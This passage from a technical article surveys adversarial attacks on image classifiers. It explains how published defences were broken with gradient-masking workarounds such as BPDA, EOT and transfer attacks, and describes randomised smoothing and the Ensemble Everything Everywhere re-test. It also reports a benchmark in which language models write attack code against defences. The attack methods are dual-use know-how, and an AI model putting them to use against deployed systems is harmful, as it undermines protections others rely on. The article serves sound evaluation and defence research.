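The case for such a measure is that a few altered pixels are a realistic kind of damage, which an ℓ∞ score barely measures. Using networks already on the leaderboard also makes the results easy to compare with their ℓ∞ scores. However, researchers haven't agreed on a value of $k$, and 20 pixels are a much larger share of a CIFAR-10 picture than of an ImageNet one. The result is also an upper bound that depends on the attack. The study therefore counts the images that only its own attack can break and those that only an existing set of sparse attacks can break, and reports the accuracy that remains after both.

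Bunzel proposes that every paper on a robust network should report its accuracy gap to an ordinary one. This requires no new attacks and shows buyers how much accuracy they give up for robustness. The weakness is that the gap depends on which ordinary network is used. For CIFAR-100 the average gap is 14, 17.5 or 29.5 points depending on the choice, so authors could pick one that makes their gap look small. Bunzel reports several gaps side by side and doesn't combine them with robust accuracy into one score, because a single score wouldn't show the two separately.

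Neither proposal adds a proven lower bound to the upper bound from attacks. Such proofs already work well on handwritten digits. One network that Croce and Hein tested has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.64 points. The two bounds are usually much further apart on harder images, especially if the network wasn't trained to make such proofs easier, so RobustBench reports only the upper one.

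## Published defences attacked again since 2018

RobustBench excludes defences that round the image, behave randomly or run a cleaning loop before classifying, because AutoAttack can't test them reliably. Researchers have to attack such defences one at a time, and few have survived. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. Athalye and colleagues attacked one batch of defences in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues attacked another in 2020. These two batches best show why the original tests missed the defences' weaknesses.

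### Three ways to lose the gradient

Seven of the nine 2018 defences gave attackers no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues found three causes and used a different method to get around each.

A shattered gradient is one that is missing or wrong, usually because of a step such as rounding. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest 0.1, and one pixel decides between two classes through the score 4·g(x) − 2.2, where g(x) is the rounded value and a positive score means the wrong class. A pixel value of 0.54 rounds to 0.5, so the score is −0.2 and the label is correct. A value of 0.541 also rounds to 0.5 and gives the same score, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't change the pixel. But 0.56 rounds to 0.6, so the score is +0.2 and the label is wrong. That change of 0.02 is within the usual budget of 8/255, or about 0.031.

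Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) fixes this. The attacker uses the real defence in the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Rounding changes a value only slightly, so the approximation can return its input unchanged, which gives it a slope of 1. The gradient in the example becomes 4 × 1 = 4, and PGD pushes the pixel up past 0.55.

This gradient is wrong at almost every point but right on average. If pixel values are spread evenly, adding 0.031 moves about 31% of them past the next rounding threshold, and each of those rises by 0.1. The average rise is 0.031, the same as without rounding. Athalye and colleagues also found that the stand-in should be used only in the backward pass. Using it in the forward pass too made the attack many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

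Random gradients come from defences that alter the image or the network by chance on each run. The gradient from one run may then be a poor guide to the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several runs:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Here $t$ is the random alteration and $t_1,\dots,t_k$ are independent draws of it. Stochastic activation pruning switches off random parts of the network. Its inventors had tested it with a single gradient step, but ten draws per step were enough to reduce its accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031.

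Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that clean the image in a loop. An attacker who computes the gradient through the loop multiplies it by some factor in every round. After 100 rounds, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, and a factor of 1.1 enlarges it almost 14,000 times. To avoid this, the attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, choosing $h$ so that the cleaning loop leaves every $h(z)$ unchanged, and then searches over $z$. The attacker can then compute the gradient without going through the loop.

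This last repair failed against Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with the closest picture that a generator network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits among the generator's own pictures, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real version searches imperfectly and altered these digits enough to spoil the attack. They then used BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time, so Defense-GAN was the only one of the seven defences that they broke just partially.

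The table gives four of the 2018 results. All figures are accuracy under attack, and the budgets differ between rows.

| Defence | Images | Claimed | Re-tested | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, without adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% | BPDA |
| Best of five image transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% | BPDA and EOT |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | EOT |
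| PixelDefend, which cleans the image with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | BPDA |

The researchers who proposed random resizing and padding as a defence dismissed an attack over many more random patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues instead drew new patterns at every step of their attack. They counted an attack on an image as successful only if it fooled the network ten times out of ten, and accuracy still fell to zero.

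### Thirteen more defences in 2020

Adaptive attacks were rare in defence papers in 2017 and appeared in about a third of them in 2018. By 2020 nearly all new defences were tested with one, according to Tramèr and colleagues, who wanted to know whether the better testing had produced better defences. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, although at least three of the defences had not had an adaptive evaluation. Using existing techniques, they reduced the performance of all thirteen to substantially below what had been claimed. The inventors of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the other didn't reply.

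Four of the results on CIFAR-10 are below, all for ℓ∞ attacks.

| Defence | Budget | Claimed | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |

k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its inventors chose it because it ruins gradients: a tiny change to the image alters which outputs survive, so the loss jumps about. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, which smoothed out the jumps. The result is much worse than adversarial training alone, which leaves a network of the same design with roughly 46% under AutoAttack. The defence had weakened the training attacks too, as thermometer encoding did in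 2018.

The error-correcting defence trains many yes-or-no classifiers on different groupings of the classes and picks the class that best fits their combined outputs. Its code squeezed each raw score into the range from 0 to 1 and then took logarithms twice, which is numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed these steps from the attack and replaced cross-entropy with a loss that compares raw scores, which brought accuracy below 20%. They lowered it further by targeting each of the nine wrong classes, with five random starts per class.

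A changed loss mattered even more against a third defence, which computes a list of features $g(x)$ and returns the class whose fixed centre $\mu_i$ is nearest. The usual attack treats the negative distances as logits. The highest was typically near 0 and the others near −200, so cross-entropy was almost flat, and the attack left 24% accuracy. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered this only to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then minimised

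$$L(x) = \|g(x)-\mu_i\|_2^2$$

for each wrong class $i$ in turn. This loss follows the rule by which the defence actually chooses a label, and it brought accuracy below 0.5%.

The ensemble defence, which trains several networks to disagree with one another, had no obvious gradient problem. It was originally tested with an attack of ten short steps, which was too few. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three attempts per image. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, reduced accuracy to zero.

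Mixup inference blends the input image with other images and averages the network's answers. The underlying network had its own form of adversarial training and already kept 42.5% accuracy under attack without the blending. In the re-test, the network with blending was about as robust as the network alone, so nearly all of the gain that the inventors had credited to blending disappeared.

One of the thirteen was a detector, which tries to reject manipulated images instead of classifying them correctly. It adds random noise to an image and checks whether the network's scores (logits) shift unusually. It reportedly caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image so that its logits matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. The detector then caught 17%, or 10% in a version with ten kinds of noise. When they also averaged over the noise, it caught none, even though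 it rejects some unaltered pictures by mistake. Standard attacks leave traces such as abnormally high confidence, but an attacker who knows what the detector measures can avoid them.

### Prompt-tuned transformers

Defences, including Ensemble Everything Everywhere, kept failing after 2020. One case involved prompt tuning, which adapts a large vision transformer to a new task without changing its weights, by learning a few extra vectors that the network processes along with the image patches. In *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* (2024), Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues applied existing adversarial training methods to such prompts. The networks looked robust under the traditional attack but kept only about 1% accuracy under an adaptive one.

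The adaptive attack simply computes each PGD step with the learned prompts in place, while the traditional attack in the study computes the gradient of the network without them. Much of what Eskandar and colleagues call gradient masking seems to come from attacking the wrong function, because the network that classifies the images includes the prompts. Any white-box attack should include them too. When the researchers generated the training attacks with the prompts in place, robust accuracy reached about 40%, and they tuned only about 1% as many parameters as in full fine-tuning. This saves storage for anyone who keeps many versions of a large transformer, although the 40% comes from the researchers' own tests.

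### Language models as attackers

Re-testing by hand is slow, and new defences appear faster than experts can attack them. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether a language model could attack defences instead. The model receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and, optionally, the paper describing the defence. It must then write a program that attacks the defence by altering the images within a set limit.

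Carlini and colleagues automatically filtered 612,495 papers down to 1,652 that might describe a defence against adversarial examples. They then narrowed these by hand to 211 with public code and sufficiently different ideas. Most of that code no longer ran, even after a few hours of work per paper, which left 46 papers with 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a Google self-study course, which had been rewritten to be short and easy to analyse.

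An attack counts as a success if it pushes accuracy below half of the clean accuracy. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 2017 has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% under AutoAttack, just above half, so AutoAttack would fail against it. A perfect attacker therefore wouldn't necessarily score 100%. An attack that cut a claimed robust accuracy of 70% to 50% would not count as a success either, even though it would show that the claim was badly inflated.

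Carlini and colleagues had each model work in four stages:

1. Rewrite the defence so that it takes an image and returns class probabilities.
2. Make that program differentiable.
3. Attack with one gradient step.
4. Extend this to many steps.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, broke 18 of the 24 course exercises (75%) but only about 13% of the 51 real defences. The exact figure for real defences is uncertain because the paper gives counts of both 6 and 9. The model's successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke fewer exercises (13, or 54%) but more real defences (11, or 21%), so ranking the two models by their exercise scores would have put them in the wrong order for real defences.

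Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first stage for 31 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Half of its 40 failures came at the first stage, which mostly involves understanding and rewriting other people's code. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Another nine failures came from defences that Claude couldn't make differentiable, which is the problem BPDA addresses. Adding a published attack on the same defence to the model's instructions hardly helped.

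Both models are several generations old by late 2026, so these scores are a historical baseline and a poor guide to what current models can do, especially since so many of the failures were in programming. The attacks were already cheap, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence depending on the model.

### A guarantee within a radius

Every re-test can only lower the upper bound on a network's robustness. Certified defences supply a lower bound, and the best-known method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described in 2019. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, classifies all the noisy copies, and returns the most common label. If that label's true share $p$ is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within an ℓ2 distance of

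$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.99, the radius is 0.58.

In the proof, the noisy copies of two nearby images form overlapping clouds, so a small change to the image can't greatly change the share of copies that receive a given label. In the worst case, the boundary between classes is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's change δ. The share then falls from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, which reaches one half exactly when δ has length $R$. The proof doesn't use gradients or depend on how the network works inside, so masked gradients can't inflate the result, and no later attack can overturn it within the radius.

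The defender has to estimate $p$ by sampling, which takes a lot of computation. If all of 100 noisy copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.375 for σ = 0.25. A radius of 0.95 takes 100,000 copies of a single image, again all with the same label. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise, which lowers clean accuracy. The radius is also small in other norms. On a CIFAR-10 picture, an ℓ2 radius of 0.58 covers every ℓ∞ change only up to about 2.7/255, a third of the usual budget.

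A certified defence guarantees only that the label stays the same for changes within a given radius, so the label may still be wrong. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) lists a "Shadow Attack" by Ghiasi and colleagues that breaks certified defences. The proof still holds, because an attacker can make a change that exceeds the radius but that people overlook. A certificate computed for the altered image then shows only that its wrong label is stable.

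### Warning signs

Most new defences have no certificate, so readers have to judge whether the attacks in the paper were strong enough. The basic signs of gradient masking are a one-step attack that beats a longer one, a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, and accuracy that persists at a very large budget. Two of the failed defences showed such signs in their own papers. For adversarially trained thermometer encoding, the white-box attack in the paper left 80% accuracy, while a black-box attack using adversarial examples from another network left 67%. For the error-correcting defence, the reported accuracy was almost 40% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. That budget lets an attacker turn every picture into the same flat grey, after which no classifier can get more than about one in ten right.

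Athalye and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues describe other results that should raise suspicion:

- A much larger budget hardly makes the attack more successful.
- Random changes fool the network where gradient attacks fail. Against one of the thirteen defences from 2020, a few thousand random tries per image brought accuracy on handwritten digits below 50%. The defence turned out to be so erratic that it mislabelled even unaltered digits 5 to 10% of the time.
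- An attack designed for the defence does no better than one that ignores it. The inventors of Mixup inference reported nearly equal results for the two when they used an adversarially trained network.
- The defence beats adversarial training without using attacked images. The diverse ensemble had reported 30.4% at a budget of 0.02, against 27.8% for an adversarially trained network.

Passing these checks is weak evidence that a defence is robust. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning sign in the paper on the noise-based detector, partly because it reported few numbers that could have revealed one.

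### A 2026 defence without adversarial training

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a clean accuracy of 86.81%. Taken at face value, the robust accuracy is higher than that of the adversarially trained networks on RobustBench. They trained their network without attacked images, and they say this took 1/358 of the computation used to train the leading networks in that group.

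The network represents features as oscillators, which are arrows of length one that the image and neighbouring arrows repeatedly turn. The neighbours are meant to pull a disturbed arrow back into line. The network first learns without labels, by predicting one altered view of a picture from another, and then learns the classes. Because its arrows start in random directions, the main test was a version of AutoAttack for randomised networks, which averages 20 gradients per step and includes only two of the usual kinds of attack, both based on APGD.

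Some of the checks give the expected results. Accuracy falls steadily with more PGD steps, from 79.8% with 10 steps to 76.1% with 100. It is 81.8% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and lower under the gradient attacks. The Square Attack result is weak evidence, though, because such attacks do poorly against networks with random outputs.

Adversarial examples computed on a ResNet-50 reduce accuracy to 70.59%, six points lower than the white-box attack does, which is a clear warning that the white-box result overstates robustness. With ℓ2 attacks, accuracy is also lower under transfer (78.5%) than under white-box PGD (82.1%). Examples from an ordinary network lower this defence's accuracy by sixteen points, compared with little more than one point for the adversarially trained network from 2017.

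Habibi and colleagues report the discrepancy and accept that stronger attacks may lower the figure further. Robust accuracy can't exceed the accuracy measured under any attack within the budget, so their defence's robust accuracy is at most 70.59%. That is below the 71.29% of the best earlier randomised defence in their comparison, although the earlier defence might also lose accuracy to a transfer attack.

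The network's robustness also depends suspiciously on the dimension of its arrows, which turn in two dimensions in the main version. With four dimensions and the same training schedule, clean accuracy rises to 92.06% but robust accuracy falls to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues conclude that robustness exists only in a narrow range of settings, but masked gradients in the two-dimensional version would produce the same pattern. Attacking the four-dimensional network, whose gradients plainly work, and testing the resulting images on the two-dimensional one would help distinguish these explanations. Such transfer attacks are strongest when the two networks are nearly alike.

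Randomness is probably not the cause. A version without random starting directions scored almost the same (76.81%), and it would be easier to test because the full AutoAttack could run on it. The repeated turning of the arrows is a more likely source of a bad gradient, but nobody has shown that it produces one. Habibi and colleagues don't report a one-step attack or one with an unlimited budget, and they didn't design an attack specifically for the oscillators.

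The network seems robust to natural disturbances, averaging 82.6% on CIFAR-10 pictures with common corruptions, only four points below its clean accuracy. This is little evidence of robustness to deliberate attacks, since networks trained on random noise also handle noise well but score almost zero under AutoAttack. The transfer result doesn't prove that the defence is broken, but thermometer encoding showed the same pattern before its accuracy fell to 30%.

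## Ensemble Everything Everywhere: a defence that passed AutoAttack and fell to an adaptive attack

Nobody has yet published an attack written for the oscillator network, but a 2024 defence with similarly high scores has been tested with one designed for it. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a set of equally tiny pictures in 100 classes, at the usual budget of 8/255 and without adversarial training. Three months later another team reported an attack that removed almost all of this accuracy, but a bug had let the attack exceed its budget. The corrected attack reduces robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 11%.

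### Four resolutions and many layers

The network receives four versions of each picture at once. A program shrinks the 32×32 original to 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4 pixels, enlarges the copies back to 32×32, and stacks all four, so the input has 12 colour channels instead of three. It also adds random noise to each version, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly alters its contrast and colour. The idea comes from the human eye, which makes small involuntary movements, so people never judge an object from a single still frame.

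In the small copies, each value summarises 4, 16 or 64 of the original pixels. Speckled changes therefore tend to cancel out, especially in the smallest copy, where an attacker needs broad patches of lighter or darker colour to have much effect. The noise is also large compared with the attack. On a scale from 0 to 1, the paper gives the noise strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, while the attack's 8/255 is about 0.03.

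An ordinary classifier takes its label from the last layer alone. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attached a small classifier to each intermediate layer of a ResNet-152 and combined the predictions from all the layers, which they call a self-ensemble. They had noticed that when an attack changes the last layer's prediction from "dog" to "car", most of the earlier layers still predict "dog". Attacks on early or middle layers also mainly changed the predictions of layers at a similar depth.

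That experiment supports the defence less than it appears to. Each attack targeted one layer and reduced that layer's accuracy to zero, so the experiment doesn't show how robust the layers are to an attack on all of them at once, which is what anyone attacking a self-ensemble would use.

### CrossMax on a small table

The simplest way to combine the layers is to average their scores, but then one badly fooled layer with a very high score can outvote the rest. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's rule, CrossMax, is meant to prevent this:

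1. In each layer, subtract the layer's highest score from all of its scores.
2. For each class, subtract the highest value that any layer now gives that class.
3. For each class, take the median over the layers, or the k-th highest value. The class with the highest result wins.

Ensemble Everything Everywhere uses the median when combining several networks of equal quality, and usually the third-highest value when combining the layers of one network. This was inspired by the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so a single extravagant bid doesn't set the price.

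Suppose three layers score a picture of a dog, and an attack has fooled the last one. Each cell gives the scores for dog, cat and car, in that order.

| Layer | Original scores | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4, 3, 1 | 0, −1, −3 | 0, 0, −3 |
| Middle | 6, 3, 2 | 0, −3, −4 | 0, −2, −4 |
| Last | 5, 2, 15 | −10, −13, 0 | −10, −12, 0 |

The original scores average 5 for dog, 2.7 for cat and 6 for car, so averaging wrongly gives "car". The medians after step 2 are 0 for dog, −2 for cat and −3 for car, so CrossMax gives "dog".

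In the table, raising the last layer's car score from 15 to 16 leaves all three medians unchanged, as do small changes to that layer's other scores, so PGD gets no gradient from the last layer. To get the answer "car", the attacker has to change a second layer's scores too, for instance by raising the early layer's car score above 4. As those scores change, the layer that sets each class's median can change, which makes the gradient jump. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe this as a cat-and-mouse game that makes the attacker's job harder. It certainly makes PGD's job harder, but k-Winners-Take-All had shown four years earlier that hindering PGD does not necessarily hinder an attacker.

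Step 2 is odd because it gives the best possible result, zero in every layer, to a class that every layer scores exactly ten points below its top class. Real scores probably vary too much between layers for this to happen often. The step made a large difference in tests on ten normally trained ResNet-18 networks with a budget of 4/255. With the same network weights each time, robust accuracy was 22% with both subtractions, 4% with neither, and 0% with the two in reverse order. Such a jump could occur because the rule protects against adversarial examples or because it disrupts the attack.

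### What the defence scored

The headline figures come from the two-attack version of AutoAttack for randomised networks. The largest model combines three self-ensembles from separate training runs. All figures below are percentages at 8/255.

| Images and network | Clean | Reported robust accuracy | Left after both attacks in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, four resolutions only | 89.2 | 41.4 | 21.9 |
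| CIFAR-10, one self-ensemble | 87.1 | 53.1 | 43.8 |
| CIFAR-10, three self-ensembles | 90.2 | 71.9 | 68.8 |
| CIFAR-100, four resolutions only | 65.7 | 25.0 | 13.3 |
| CIFAR-100, one self-ensemble | 65.7 | 46.3 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-100, three self-ensembles | 67.7 | 48.2 | 37.3 |

The last two columns would agree for a network without randomness. They apparently differ here because the accuracies are calculated differently. AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified once an attack has fooled the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe their figure as the accuracy when the attacked images go back into the network, which draws new noise and sometimes recovers the correct label.

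The inventors' count is reasonable for an attacker who gets one try and can't control the noise, but it changes how the defence compares with others. The best network on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table at the time scored 42.67%, so the new defence was about five points ahead by the inventors' count and about five points behind by AutoAttack's. The CIFAR-10 figure of 71.9% comes from only 128 test images, so it is uncertain by about eight points either way.

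Adding a small amount of adversarial training, with one gradient step per image, raised the reported figures to 78.1% and 51.3%, both of which would have been records.

### Why people found it convincing

Passing AutoAttack was one reason to take the defence seriously, since earlier defences without adversarial training had often scored near zero on it. Another was that when Fort and Lakshminarayanan changed an image to make the network classify it differently, the result looked like the new class to a person too. The attack turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle, a cloud into the snow on a mountain, and an elephant into a green, spiky dinosaur. Starting from a plain grey image, the same procedure produced recognisable objects, whereas with an ordinary network it produces what looks like noise.

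Masked gradients usually give no useful direction for changing an image, so gradients that can be used to draw an apple seem to work properly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan went further and proposed that a model whose adversarial examples look meaningful to people will also be robust. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, who re-tested the defence in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), considered the pictures perhaps even more convincing than the attack results.

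One problem with this argument is that the pear and the elephant came from 400 gradient steps with changes of up to 128/255, sixteen times the usual budget of 8/255. They show that the gradient contains information about what an apple looks like, but not that following it leads to the most damaging change within 8/255.

The other problem is that, in the original paper, Fort and Lakshminarayanan also made recognisable pictures by attacking seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers, which have no special robustness. They built the change to the image as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and added noise and random shifts during the attack. If several resolutions and some noise are enough to make attacks on a fragile network look meaningful, the meaningful pictures from the defended network may reflect its resolutions and noise, and be weak evidence of its robustness.

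The defence was also appealing because it needed little computation. In the blog post *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment* (2024), Fort estimated that it took 100 to 1,000 times less than comparable defences. Readers of the post mostly praised the results. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also presented the defence at a workshop of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, in December 2024, after the re-test had come out.

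### Three checks for masked gradients

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had looked for gradient masking themselves. They took a CIFAR-100 self-ensemble with light adversarial training and replaced the last step of CrossMax with a plain average. Robust accuracy fell from 57.8% to 39.1%. They reasoned that accuracy would have collapsed if the defence relied on gradient masking, so masking was very unlikely.

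This check tests only one possible cause. The simplified network still had its random noise and its four resolutions, and if the noise was also misleading the attack, the 39.1% figure was inflated too. A better test would have been to compute adversarial examples on the simplified network and try them on the full defence.

Zhang and colleagues ran two other checks before writing their attack. They plotted the loss for small changes around an image. If a network has useful gradients, the plot shows a fairly smooth slope that PGD can climb. Here it was covered in spikes, so the direction that raises the loss at one point is a poor guide to how the loss changes a short distance away.

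Their second check was a unit test, a programmer's term for a small test with a known correct answer. It modifies the network so that every image is sure to have an adversarial example within the budget, then runs the attack. A sound attack should find nearly all of them, but this one passed only 60% of the time. When the same kind of attack failed on the real defence, that was therefore poor evidence that no adversarial example existed.

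### From 62% to 11%

The re-test started from a version of the defence that scored 61.8% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues then improved the attack one step at a time. These are the corrected figures, all at 8/255:

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | – |
| PGD with many steps | 54.0% | −7.8 |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | −21.4 |
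| The same, averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | −5.1 |
| The same, with further tuning | 11.3% | −16.2 |
| Best of two attacks for each image | 10.9% | −0.4 |

Longer PGD already did better than AutoAttack, which normally matches or beats plain PGD. This suggests that gradient-based attacks could do much better than AutoAttack did, even with CrossMax in place.

The largest single gain came from removing CrossMax while computing the attack. Zhang and colleagues ran PGD on a copy of the model with the same weights but no CrossMax, so it could target all the layers at once instead of the few that decide each class's result. They then tested the resulting images on the full defence. This attack beat the one computed directly on the full defence by 21 points, a clear case of gradient masking. It also answers the argument from the layers' independence, because it shows that changes within the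 budget can fool the layers together.

The last row counts an image as robust only if it survives two attacks. This barely changes the result, so the second attack found almost nothing that the first had missed. The 16 points from tuning are less reassuring for the defence, because when tuning improves an attack that much, more tuning may well lower the figure further.

On CIFAR-100 the same approach reduced robust accuracy from 48% to 14%.

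Zhang and colleagues ran these attacks on 100 test images, so the 11% is uncertain by about six points either way. The true figure for the whole test set could plausibly be 5% or 17%, but not anywhere near 62%. It is also far below the 44% that the adversarially trained network from 2017 keeps under AutoAttack. The five-point gain from averaging is too small to measure precisely with so few images.

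AutoAttack has missed weaknesses of this size in other randomised ensembles. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov and colleagues (2025) built one to expose weaknesses in AutoAttack rather than to propose a defence. They placed an extra convolutional module in front of an adversarially trained network. The ensemble scored 90.8% on CIFAR-10 under the full AutoAttack but 18.2% under an adaptive attack. The 90.8% should have looked suspicious to anyone who knew the leaderboard, where the best networks score about 74%. The 72% from Fort and Lakshminarayanan was harder to doubt because it was within the range of established results.

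### The bug in the first re-test

The first version of the re-test, from November 2024, reported robust accuracy near zero. Fort tried to reproduce this with his own program, which tracked how much each image differed from the original, and got inconsistent results. He found the cause in the other team's code, as he describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025).

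The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Within each round, the code kept the image within 8/255 of its starting point. But each new round started from the previous round's output instead of the original photograph, so the largest change grew from 8/255 after one round to about 15.8/255 after two and 23.6/255 after three. With 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, enough to obscure the picture with noise. One example in Fort's note has a clearly visible change of 83/255.

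Zhang agreed with the diagnosis when Fort wrote to him on 10 December 2024. Two days later Florian Tramèr, the senior member of the team, wrote publicly, "This was an unfortunate mistake, sorry about that." The team corrected the code, repeated the attacks and published new figures in February 2025. The new figures still supported their main conclusion, that most of the defence's score comes from masked gradients, but not their earlier claim of "near zero".

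Tramèr and his colleague Nicholas Carlini had helped write much of the standard advice on testing defences, so inexperience doesn't explain the mistake. Bugs in attacks are probably common, but most, unlike this one, make the defence look better because the attack stalls or moves in the wrong direction. The defence's inventors have little reason to investigate a favourable result, but good reason to look for bugs that make an attack too strong.

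An attack that exceeds its budget is also much easier to catch than a false claim of robustness. Anyone can check an adversarial example by subtracting the original image, finding the largest change, and running the classifier again, several times if it is random. A single line of code at the end of the attack would have rejected every image that exceeded the budget. No similar check exists for a claim of robustness, because a failed attack produces no adversarial example to inspect.

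### What Fort still disputes

Fort argued in January 2025 that the defence keeps meaningful robustness against properly limited attacks. He had attacked a CIFAR-100 self-ensemble that used all 54 layers of the ResNet-152 and measured more than 20% robustness. He also pointed out that the other team had worked from his quick public demonstration, not the strongest version.

Fort was right that some accuracy remains. The corrected re-test found 11% and 14%, well above the 0% of an ordinary network. The two sides' CIFAR-100 figures are compatible because they describe different versions. But Fort calls his number preliminary, and like any result from an attack, it is an upper bound. Adversarially trained networks on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard average 32% under AutoAttack, so even if the 54-layer version keeps somewhat more than 20%, the original claim to beat them no longer holds.

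Fort also questions what should count as a successful attack. He found that changes within 8/255 that fooled his network often fooled people too. At a lecture at EPFL, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most took an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain, as the network had. If a change alters what a picture shows, the network's new answer arguably shouldn't count as an error.

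The principle is sound, and Bartoldson and colleagues documented the same effect more systematically on CIFAR-10. But two images are very little evidence of how often it happens here, especially since the audience chose from a short list and the pictures were so small that a house may be hard to recognise to begin with.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 (28%) of their network's 2,629 failures invalid. As a rough estimate, if the same share applied to the 89 failures per 100 images in the CIFAR-10 re-test, about 25 would be excluded, and the defence would get 11 of the remaining 75 right, or 15%. The share could be higher for Fort's network, whose adversarial examples are unusually meaningful to people. But most of the successful attacks would have to be invalid for the result to come close to the original claim.

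## Detectors of generated images built on vision transformers

A detector of generated images decides whether a picture is real or came from an image generator, unlike the classifiers discussed so far, which name the object in it. Many current detectors get their features from a public vision transformer. They usually recognise pictures from new generators better than older CNN detectors do, but small deliberate changes to a picture fool both about equally easily. An attacker may need only the public transformer inside the detector.

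### A frozen transformer with a small head

A typical example is UnivFD, which Ojha and colleagues published in 2023. It uses the image half of CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures. The transformer is frozen, meaning that its weights stay as they are. For a picture $x$ it produces features $e(x)$, here a list of 768 numbers, and a small "head" turns them into a score:

$$s(x) = w^\top e(x) + b$$

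The detector flags the picture as generated if the score reaches a threshold τ. Training on pictures labelled real or generated sets only $w$ and $b$, 769 numbers in all. Other detectors use DINO instead of CLIP, or a head with two or three layers.

Researchers built older detectors by training a whole CNN for the task. In 2020, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on real photographs and pictures from ProGAN, a generator that predates diffusion models. Such a network can do well in training by relying on traces peculiar to ProGAN, and it may then label any picture without those traces as real. Ojha and colleagues argued that features learned for another purpose avoid this bias.

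Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared several detectors on two image collections, ForenSynths and GenImage, in *Rethinking the Use of Vision Transformers for AI-Generated Image Detection*. They trained the detectors on ProGAN pictures for ForenSynths and on pictures from the diffusion model ADM for GenImage. The averages below exclude the generator used in training, so each covers seven unseen generators. Average precision measures how well the scores rank generated pictures above real ones, without depending on a chosen threshold.

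| Detector | ForenSynths, accuracy | Average precision | GenImage, accuracy | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 by Wang and colleagues | 63.6% | 85.2% | 71.2% | 91.3% |
| NPR, based on neighbouring pixels | 91.4% | 95.5% | 63.5% | 88.2% |
| UnivFD, frozen CLIP | 87.5% | 98.0% | 81.1% | 89.5% |
| MoLD, frozen CLIP, all layers | 90.2% | 99.4% | 86.6% | 98.0% |

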